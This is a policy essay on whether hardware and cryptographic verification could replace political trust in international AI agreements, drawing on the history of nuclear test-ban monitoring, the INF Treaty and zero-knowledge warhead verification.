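# Technical verification as a substitute for political trust in AI governance

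## The proposal to replace trust with verification

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), technical verification means using hardware, cryptography and software to check whether the companies or states developing AI are keeping to limits they have agreed on. The idea borrows from nuclear arms control. Its supporters hope it can get around an old obstacle to agreements between rivals. Both sides may prefer a slower, more careful pace but race anyway because neither can see what the other is doing.

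Two developers, or two governments, may each prefer joint restraint to a race, but prefer a race to holding back alone, because whoever holds back alone falls behind and still has to live with whatever the other side builds. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma. It cites an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too.

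Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. They argue that without verification, states can be unable to make deals they would otherwise want. Their example is the end of the Cold War, when new methods for verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. AI has no comparable verification methods yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, neither includes verification or enforcement.

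### The basic terms

Verification is any process by which one party checks whether another is following agreed rules. The prover shows that it complies, and the verifier checks. Under many agreements, each state has to do both. Political trust is the expectation that another party will keep its commitments where nobody can fully check them. It is built through negotiation, institutions and past conduct.

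Traditional inspection works less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, which is good evidence of what the uranium is for, but computations, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note, leave no physical traces. An inspector with enough access to a data centre to check compliance might also discover secrets or weaknesses that the owner has good reason to hide. Most of the technical proposals are meant to reduce this transparency-security trade-off, and they use the same few building blocks.

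*Attestation* is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. The device's chip signs the statement with a secret key it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The *root of trust* is the component or key that every later check depends on but cannot test. If someone copies the secret key out of the chip, they can forge statements that will pass every later check.

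A *cryptographic commitment* is a short string, computed from a piece of data, that fixes the data without revealing it. A developer can give a verifier the string now and the data a year later, and the verifier can recompute the string to check whether the data has changed. This doesn't show whether the data was accurate in the first place. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true, such as that a training run stayed under some size limit, and reveals nothing else. For AI, such proofs still take so much computation that only fairly narrow uses are practical, according to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse. *Confidential computing*, the most mature of these tools, runs a program in a protected part of a processor, where even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter it.

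### How much detection is enough

A simple example with invented payoffs shows what such tools can contribute. Two developers have agreed to hold back. Each gets 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it and race. If only one cheats and the other doesn't notice, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without checks, each developer does better by cheating whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other keeps the agreement, 1 rather than 0 if it doesn't), so both cheat and each gets 1.

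Now add a check that catches cheating with probability *p*, and suppose that a party that catches the other leaves the agreement, which returns both sides to racing. The cheat can expect

5(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 5 − 4*p*

and honest restraint still pays 3. Cheating stops paying when 5 − 4*p* is at most 3, which means *p* must be at least 0.5. That is a surprisingly low bar. A detector no better than a coin toss would hold this agreement together.

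But if the value of a lead rises from 5 to 20, as it might for a government that believes whoever gets ahead will stay ahead, the condition becomes 20 − 19*p* ≤ 3, and *p* has to be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. The detector that was good enough when the lead was worth 5 no longer is, even though it hasn't changed. Writers on the subject do take large prizes seriously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, assumes adversaries that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks.

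The response matters even more than the prize. If nobody reacts to a detected breach, the cheat keeps the full 5 (or 20), and no value of *p* is enough to deter cheating. In most real cases, a response is possible but not certain. Let *q* be the chance that the other side acts on what it has found. In the original example, the product *pq* must reach 0.5, so even a perfect detector fails if the would-be cheat puts the chance of a response at 40%. A harsher response lowers the required *p*. With the lead worth 20, a penalty that leaves a caught cheat at −14 brings it back down to 0.5.

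False alarms reduce the value of honest restraint. If the check wrongly accuses an honest party with probability *f*, and the accusation also ends the agreement, that value falls to 3 − 2*f* and the required *p* rises to 0.5 + *f*/2.

Better technique raises *p* and lowers *f*, but the value of a lead depends on each side's interests, and the likelihood and severity of a response depend on politics. Detection alone would be enough only if neither side wanted to win by cheating (if a secret lead were worth 2, say, against 3 for joint restraint). In that case, fear would be the only thing driving the race, and good information would remove the fear. Much of the optimism about verification seems to me to assume something close to this situation without arguing for it.

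The literature on AI agreements mostly leaves the response to violations to governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a verification-based agreement in which the hardware does not enforce the norms, and states comply because they expect others to retaliate through other channels. Under some proposals, the chip itself would block a forbidden computation, so the decision to respond would be made in advance by whoever wrote the rules rather than during a crisis.

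### The technological fix

The hope of getting around a political problem by technical means is much older than AI. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the best-known statement of it in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), where he asked whether there were "Quick Technological Fixes" for social problems. He meant technologies that would either eliminate a problem without requiring people to change their attitudes, or alter it enough to make a solution more feasible. Eliminating a problem is very different from making it easier to solve, and both ideas appear throughout the AI debate.

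Weinberg reasoned that solving a social problem requires persuading many people to behave differently, whereas a technical project needs far fewer decisions. Once Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine) describes that project as Weinberg's model case, a technology that neutralised an enemy and bypassed diplomacy and alliances. Weinberg also admired the intra-uterine device, because a woman had to decide on it only once, while the pill required her to renew her motivation daily. A check built into a chip has a similar attraction. States would have to find the will to install it, but after that compliance would depend less on their resolve from month to month.

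War was Weinberg's boldest example. He credited Edward Teller, the physicist behind the hydrogen bomb, with perhaps the nearest thing to a quick fix for it. In his view, the bomb made large-scale war so plainly suicidal that self-preservation restrained people where moral teaching had failed, without making them any more tolerant. If asked whether religious leaders or weapons technologists had done more for peace, he would vote for the technologists.

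He did not think the peace kept by the hydrogen bomb was safe. He considered it unstable in the short term because an aggressor still had a large advantage, and in the long term because of the gulf between rich and poor nations. Technological solutions, he wrote, tend to be "incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another." By the end of the essay he had granted most of his critics' case, writing that putting a fix into effect takes "a positive social action" and that "Technology will never replace social engineering." But technology could usefully widen the options and buy time.

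However, Weinberg's remedies for the instability of the bomb were also technological. He proposed civil defence to counter the aggressor's advantage and nuclear desalination to counter poverty. The French thinker Jacques Ellul would have predicted this. In *The Technological Society*, he used "technique" to cover methods of organisation and policing as well as machines, and argued that its development poses mainly technical problems, which only further technique can resolve. For example, kitchen waste-disposal units make housework easier but pollute the rivers, so someone must find a way to put oxygen back into the water. Hardware verification fits this pattern fairly well. A chip that reports on its own use needs a protective enclosure, the enclosure needs a tamper detector, and someone must monitor the supply chain for the whole assembly. Ellul's account is weaker on where such a series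 stops. In the AI proposals, it tends to stop when governments declare themselves satisfied. That is a political act, and Ellul's view of technique as a self-driving system leaves little room for it.

In *Nature* in December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for telling when a technological fix is likely to work. The ASU News article *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them.

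- The technology must largely contain the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.
- People must be able to judge its effects by relatively clear and uncontroversial criteria.
- Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three rules, and work well even in a health system that Sarewitz and Nelson call dysfunctional. Teaching reading meets none of them, and a century of research has produced no clearly superior method. Sarewitz and Nelson say that when a problem fails the rules, governments should present research on it as exploration with a significant chance of failure, and should not promise results soon. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz describe the original rules as a broad heuristic for assessing technology, and propose turning them into a formal screening procedure, as one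 part of a wider process of choice and policy-making.

AI verification meets some parts of this standard better than others. A detector does not contain the whole solution, because detection is only one of the steps between agreement and restraint, as the calculation above shows. Rivals could share a clear criterion such as "this training run used fewer than so many operations", but not "this model is safe". An existing core is available in confidential computing, which is already on sale in recent Nvidia chips, though a version that could withstand a determined state would be harder to build. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates for useful hardware verification between states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

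### Strong and weak claims

Proponents of AI verification make two claims that are easy to confuse. The stronger is that verification makes trust between rivals unnecessary, and the weaker is that it reduces the trust an agreement needs.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and would not require the two countries to trust each other. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, say that a neutral inspector would ideally check compliance and share only the verdict, but that no institution exists that all the major powers would trust to do this. They therefore propose secure hardware on AI chips "to act as a trusted third party". Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe evidence of compliance that is "impossible to counterfeit"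 and conclude that coordination "need not depend on blind trust".

The word "blind" matters in that last phrase, because the same essay speaks of building "justified trust" in the mechanisms. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that this would require an open design that every party can audit, an enclosure that resists state-level attackers, and a supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction. The strong claim is therefore that states can stop trusting each other once they trust a device. This claim comes in large part from people with a stake in the device. Ammann co-authored the hardware proposal and works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the British funding body that commissioned it, though she wrote the essay in an independent capacity. These ties don't justify dismissing the argument, but they are a reason to look for the same conclusion from people without a stake.

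Most of the other technical work makes only the weak claim. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* defines verification as giving one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western authors, uses almost the same words and sets out to explore verification's limits as well as its possibilities. Harack and colleagues think verification gives states more options, but they call all the tools imperfect and would combine several to cover each one's weaknesses.

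In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) takes a position between the camps. He argues that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a treaty without revealing their secrets, and he considers confidential computing probably good enough to start with commercial models. He also warns that either country might well break current versions of the technology if it tried hard.

A footnote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) provides the most telling evidence for the weak claim. It lists checks that become unnecessary depending on whom a state already trusts. A state that trusts the chip's designer to check that the layout matches the published design does not need to verify the layout itself, and one that trusts the counters on the chip can do without separate sensors outside it. The amount of verification an agreement needs therefore depends partly on how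 much trust is missing, and each pair of rivals will need a different set of checks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals may need to develop verification tools together if both are to trust the results, and notes that joint development could give a competitor sensitive knowledge about hardware.

### What to ask of each case

How far the strong claim holds depends on what a given technique does in a given dispute, so general argument will not settle it. Answering a few questions about each case makes the technique's role clear.

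Assessing a verification technique means comparing what the parties had to take on trust before it with what they have to take on trust now. A signed report from a chip may spare a government from relying on its rival's word but require it to trust the factory that made the chip.

Someone has to decide what counts as a breach, how much remaining doubt is tolerable, and who can change these standards. Petrie and colleagues allow for rules that anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states could set and update. Even on identical hardware, the regime would be very different depending on who controlled the rules.

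The prover usually has the most to lose from what a check exposes, but not always. Harack points out that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and that a prover who sees the test in advance can train a model to pass it.

The effect of a verification technique also depends on what follows a breach and who has to decide on it. In the calculation, this explained why a detector of modest quality held an agreement together while a perfect one had no effect. Once these questions are answered, one can ask whether the technique removed the political question, narrowed it, or moved it somewhere less visible.

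## The nuclear test ban: how much certainty is enough

Governments have argued since 1958 about whether they could detect a rival's secret nuclear tests. Seismology has improved greatly in that time, so the test ban is a good case for studying how better detection affects a political dispute.

### The experts' network

In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban. Over 30 sessions they went through the traces an explosion leaves: pressure waves in air and water, seismic waves in the ground, radio signals and radioactive debris. Tests in the open looked fairly easy to catch. CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* gives the experts' view that ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could pick up fallout from a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere 5 to 20 days later. (A kiloton is the energy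 of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

Underground tests were harder to verify because rock traps the debris, so almost the only evidence is seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault that pushes the ground towards some stations and pulls it away from others. When the signal is strong, a seismologist can often tell the two apart from the direction of the first movement at several stations, but the first movement of a weak signal is lost in background noise.

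The experts therefore asked for 160 to 170 stations on land and about 10 on ships, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes their estimate that, even with this network, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look the same as a deep underground explosion of about five kilotons. They proposed sending inspectors to the site of any suspicious event the instruments could not identify.

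In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the finding that effective supervision of a test ban was technically possible. He added that progress also depended on whether the countries involved were willing to accept the controls.

The technical consensus weakened within months. That autumn the United States carried out a series of tests in Nevada, and American officials concluded from the seismic data that the Geneva findings on underground tests needed substantial revision. Then physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The hot gas expands into the cavity and presses on the walls too weakly to crush the rock, so much less energy escapes as seismic waves.

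Seismologists call this decoupling, and it works. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the greatest reduction on record made an explosion in a salt dome look 70 times smaller than it was. In other rock, the factor would be 20 to 40.

### Three inspections or seven

The experts had proposed on-site inspections to resolve doubtful events, but these inspections became the main obstacle to a treaty. In 1959, almost ten months into the negotiations, Senator Hubert Humphrey told the US Senate that only the number of inspections really stood in the way of agreement. By early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three a year and the United States was asking for seven. Inspections provided assurance but also created opportunities for espionage, an early case of the transparency-security trade-off.

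*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that no technical expert had produced either number. Each was a government's judgement about how much doubt it should accept. An example with invented figures shows the difference between them. Suppose that Soviet territory produces 20 doubtful events in a year, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that a visit always exposes a test. If one of the 20 is a test, three inspections have a 15% chance (3/20) of finding it, and seven have a 35% chance.

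But a state developing a new weapon would probably need more than one test. If five of the 20 events are tests, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them is

1 − C(15, 3)/C(20, 3) ≈ 0.60 with three inspections

1 − C(15, 7)/C(20, 7) ≈ 0.92 with seven,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* events from *n*. In the earlier example of two AI developers, deterring a cheat took a 0.5 chance of detection when the prize was modest and about 0.89 when it was large. By those standards, three inspections would satisfy a government that put the lower value on cheating, and only seven would satisfy one that put the higher value on it. Seismologists can estimate how many doubtful events there will be, but they have no special knowledge of what a secret test is worth.

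The inspection procedures mattered as well as the number of inspections. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American side argued in the 1963 talks that a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block the visits.

The negotiators gave up on a complete ban. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the others' borders. Only underground tests seemed to require inspectors on a rival's soil, so the three governments avoided the inspection problem by leaving those tests out. This also allowed their weapons programmes to continue, and the United States kept testing underground until 1992.

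The technical case for leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty was weaker than it seemed at the time. The monitoring network experts designed in 1958 was never built, but it would have performed far better than governments then said a complete ban required.

### Who decides what is adequate

Daley takes his explanation of such disputes from *The Politics of Verification*, Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. The uncertainty has bounds, because instruments have measurable detection limits and false-alarm rates, and evasion has costs. Within those bounds, political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Opponents of a test ban could take the real uncertainty about cavities, make the assumptions most generous to a cheat, and treat any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters could emphasise the difficulty of evasion and the consequences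 of being caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science.

The largest explosion a cheat could hide by decoupling is roughly the smallest explosion a network can detect multiplied by the muffling factor, and estimates of both vary widely. Today's global network can identify explosions from about 500 tons. With the salt-dome factor of 70, a cheat could in theory hide 35 kilotons, more than twice the Hiroshima bomb. But Liang cites two experts at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory who think the network could detect explosions of a few tons or less near known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of old tests. With a threshold of five tons and the lowest factor for rock, 20, a cheat could hide at most 100 tons.

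The first answer is 350 times the second, and it does not account for the difficulty of digging a cavity that size unnoticed and keeping the radioactive gas inside.

Even allies could interpret the same findings differently. In March 1962, after American and British officials had agreed on technical conclusions, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* warned that Britain might use them to support its own views on relying on national detection systems. The United States did not consider the conclusions a reason to stop insisting on an international system for underground tests.

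Treaty supporters can abuse Gallagher's argument too. If adequacy is a political judgement, they can dismiss even reasonable requests for better monitoring as obstruction. A fairer test of objectors is whether they say in advance what level of detection would satisfy them, and whether they keep to that standard once the instruments reach it.

### What better instruments achieved

The instruments did become good enough to verify a test ban, through cooperation that began long before there was a treaty. In 1976 an international Group of Scientific Experts started work in Geneva, with seismologists from both blocs and neutral countries. They designed a worldwide network and tested it in three large trials between 1984 and 1995. Daley considers this evidence that shared technical testing can precede political agreement, but he calls the group an imperfect model for AI because its work took two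 decades and relied on established arms-control institutions.

The superpowers had also agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified the treaty and doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) explained that a network monitoring such a limit has to estimate an explosion's size as well as detect and identify it. The network must also "defeat adequately any credible attempt to evade or spoof the monitoring network". This is a technical specification, but someone still has to decide what counts as "adequately" and "credible".

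In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, the Americans in Kazakhstan and the Soviets in Nevada. They buried a cable close to the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave an estimate of the yield to compare with the seismic estimates. The two governments then agreed on detailed verification rules, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force in 1990.

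Six years later, on 10 September 1996, the UN General Assembly endorsed a complete ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by 158 votes to 3 (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the monitoring network. In a February statement, the CTBTO (2026) reported that 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified. The network monitors seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive material. It has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Its detection threshold is about 500 tons, a tenth of the five kilotons that troubled the experts in 1958.

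In 1963 a government without its own seismic network had to take the superpowers' word for what had happened underground. Member states can now consult an international organisation, a further benefit that detection thresholds don't measure. They still have to trust the people who run the stations and interpret the signals.

The US Senate still rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, when ratification needed two-thirds. Opponents said that the network could not detect very small or muffled tests, and that the United States might need to test again to keep its own arsenal reliable. The first objection was stronger at the time because the network was still being built. Better monitoring could not have resolved the second, which was unrelated to detection.

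The first objection also persists because the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, which the five recognised nuclear powers understand to include any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. No remote sensor can verify a limit of zero, so however far the detection threshold falls, opponents can still worry about smaller explosions.

Thirty years after its adoption, the treaty is still not in force. *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) reports 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, but 44 named states must all ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and nine of them have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia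 revoked its ratification in 2023.

States have nevertheless almost stopped testing. More than 2,000 nuclear tests took place before the treaty opened for signature, and fewer than a dozen have taken place since, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). This is probably partly because of the network, since any sizeable test would be public knowledge within hours. But the big powers also had their own reasons to stop. The United States, for example, had already stopped in 1992 and now relies on supercomputer simulations and other tools to check its warheads.

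### The tremor of June 2020

The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and it still lacks the ratifications it needs. This became important in February 2026, when the United States accused China of a secret test.

In the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, said that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its testing. The same day, the CTBTO (2026) replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time.

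Eleven days later a second American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nor test site, 720 kilometres away. *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (Landay, 2026) reports that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The CTBTO then said that the station had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below its threshold, and that it could not determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

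Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR (2026) that the balance of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak, came from a single station and could have been natural. China called the accusation groundless.

Yeaw said he had looked at additional data, so he may have had better grounds than the outside experts, but the rest of the world cannot check. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could have looked for evidence on the ground, but neither the accusing country nor the accused has ratified it.

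Seismology also can't determine how much a hidden test matters. According to the National Academies report that Liang cites, explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve more advanced designs. Governments might disagree about whether that is tolerable.

In his speech, DiNanno also discussed what follows a breach, quoting the American strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that the political and military consequences of a violation are what count, since they determine whether the violator gains. President Trump had already said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps toward resuming tests that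 year, though he believed it was still exploring its options.

On 30 September the United States set off an underground chemical explosion that it said would help it detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, proposed a simpler remedy in which the United States, Russia and China would use radiation detectors to observe one another's permitted experiments. Kimball's association and other groups had suggested similar measures in 2005, but some states dismissed the idea as premature. The three governments could use existing sensors and would need only one another's permission to bring them.

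### Whether the thaw or the method came first

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 better supports the optimists. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let inspectors check that they had done so. Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with making the treaty possible.

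The INF Treaty's verification was strong. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic. The INF Treaty scored 53.74, close behind the two later treaties on long-range weapons, START I (58.69) and New START (56.84).

But the methods were not very advanced. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that on-site inspections under the American-Soviet arms treaties mostly involved simple measurement. Inspectors could have measured missiles in 1963. The difference by 1987 was that Mikhail Gorbachev's government was willing to let them in. Miars and colleagues likewise attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", because each side had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks from the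 other. The treaty also banned a whole class of missiles, which is easier to check than a limit on their number because a single missile is a violation.

The thaw seems to have come before inspections, which then made further agreements easier. Washington and Moscow tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to the more sensitive long-range ones, and Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The test ban differed in that the Group of Scientific Experts already had a design ready when the Cold War ended, so the negotiators of the 1990s did not have to start from nothing. Technical preparation can therefore affect how much rivals achieve during a thaw, but the test-ban record gives little reason to think that it can produce one.

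Detection did not save the INF Treaty either. The United States withdrew in 2019 after concluding that Russia had broken the treaty, which Russia denied. DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that American missiles of the type the treaty had banned were now close to deployment.

States often make agreements with no formal checks. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, taken from an Uppsala University database, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. At the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification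 in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

Tefera and colleagues conclude that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use verification in place of trust. Their evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from a two-day research workshop in April 2026 and counts every agreement equally, whatever was at stake. Agreements in the lowest category can also still be monitored. The 1963 treaty, for example, contains no provisions for inspection or reporting, and its parties have used their own instruments to monitor compliance. Baker found no clear case of anyone violating it.

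## Confirming a nuclear warhead without revealing its design

According to *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015), inspectors under the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow counted warheads only indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them. This left out warheads in storage. A treaty that limited all warheads, or required each side to dismantle some, would need inspectors to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead. Otherwise a state could hand over a dummy and keep the warhead.

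The owner can't simply open the container for inspectors, because warhead designs are among a state's most closely guarded secrets and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states acquire the weapons. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea argues that this duty logically covers disclosures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked inspectorate where he worked. The inspector must therefore become confident that the object is a warhead without learning anything about how it works, which is an extreme form of the transparency-security trade-off.

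### Information barriers

The first solution was the information barrier, a device that keeps the detailed measurements of a warhead from the inspector. It compares readings from a radiation detector with criteria the parties have agreed on and displays only a pass or a fail, for example as a green or red light.

Both parties have reason to distrust such a device. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), distinguish certification, which assures the owner that the device cannot leak information, from authentication, which assures the inspector that it really measures the object and that nobody has rigged the light. The device will probably stay with the owner between inspections, which gives the owner opportunities to tamper with it.

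From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked in the Trilateral Initiative on a system for inspecting warhead material without revealing weapon designs. They considered confirming that objects were warheads, but decided that this would raise much greater security concerns and require authenticated reference warheads. They chose instead to confirm only that a container held weapons-grade plutonium. Their device would check that plutonium was present, that it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and that its mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

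These tests are easier to agree on than a full comparison with a known warhead, but also easier to cheat. Glaser and his co-authors point out that an owner who knows the thresholds knows exactly how far it can cheat without failing. If the minimum were two kilograms, the owner could remove half the plutonium from a four-kilogram component and still pass.

By November 2001 the two governments were close to a model agreement, but the new Bush and Putin administrations had less interest in it. In 2002 they declared the initiative a success and closed it, leaving each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). The initiative's final report found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. That seems optimistic, since Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of the project,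 later listed authentication of the instrument among the unresolved issues.

Britain and Norway began working on authentication in 2007. Their scientists designed an information barrier that checked only the ratio of the two plutonium isotopes, and in 2012 they tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They wrote the software in two versions, one in a high-level programming language and one in code much closer to the machine's own instructions, to learn which was easier to authenticate. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

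In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played inspectors from the fictional state of Luvania at a British nuclear weapons site. The British hosts had been told to put security first and not to volunteer help, so they withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors could not work out whether the hosts might be able to fool a detector there, and left without an inspection strategy. Britain and Norway are allies, and rivals would probably be less forthcoming.

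The two governments concluded that verification must produce high confidence however much the two sides trust each other. Confidence here rests on evidence, and trust on beliefs about the other side's intentions. But their inspectors became more confident when the hosts were helpful, and the governments warn that inspectors can mistake growing trust in a host for confidence in the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confidence was also easily disrupted in a joint American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011.

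### A measurement that leaves no secret to hide

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposed verifying warheads without ever recording their secret design. It adapted zero-knowledge proofs, a technique from cryptography that also has uses for AI models, to physical objects.

Suppose Alice has two cups with 37 marbles in each and wants to show Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. She privately puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He learns that the cups matched but not how many marbles they held, because Alice could have prepared the buckets to reach 100 with any other equal pair.

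If the cups held 37 and 30, Alice could prepare buckets of 63 and 70, but she would need Bob to pair them correctly. If he paired them the other way round, he would count 107 and 93.

In the warhead version, a beam of neutrons takes the place of the marbles. Dense parts of a warhead block more neutrons, so an array of detectors behind it would normally record a shadow image, or radiograph. The proposed detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny liquid droplets. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in place. The owner can therefore partly fill a tube with bubbles before the inspection, and the tube stores the result without electronics.

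The inspection proceeds as follows.

1. The parties agree on the total number of bubbles that each detector should show at the end, and on how large a deviation counts as a failure.
2. The owner privately preloads each detector with the complement of the expected image, meaning the agreed total minus the bubbles that a genuine warhead would add at that position.
3. The inspector randomly chooses which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
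4. The owner exposes both to the neutron beam, and the parties count the bubbles.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. Behind a thin part of the warhead, the beam would add 400 bubbles, so the owner preloads 600. Behind a thick part it would add 250, so the owner preloads 750. If the object is genuine, every detector ends at about 1,000, as it would with nothing in the beam, and the inspector sees a blank image. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to add 500 bubbles behind the thin part instead of 400, the detector there ends at about 1,100. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32 (its square root), so an excess of 100 stands out.

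Random variation in the counts could reveal the design. If the owner preloaded exactly 600 bubbles every time, only the last 400 would vary, by about 20, and an inspector who saw many results could calculate the 400 from that variation. The owner therefore preloads with neutrons too, so the preload also varies randomly. The combined count then varies by 32 at every position, whatever is in the beam.

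### How repetition defeats a cheat

An owner with one fake warhead can preload a second set of detectors to match it. When the inspector tests the fake against a genuine reference, the cheat succeeds if the inspector happens to put each set behind the matching object, which has a probability of one half. If every round uses new preloads and a new random choice, the chance of going undetected for *N* rounds is 0.5^*N*, which is 25% for two rounds, 12.5% for three and about 3% for five.

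Under the deterrence thresholds from the earlier example of two AI developers, one round would deter cheating if the prize were modest, and four rounds, which give a 94% chance of detection, would deter it if the prize were large.

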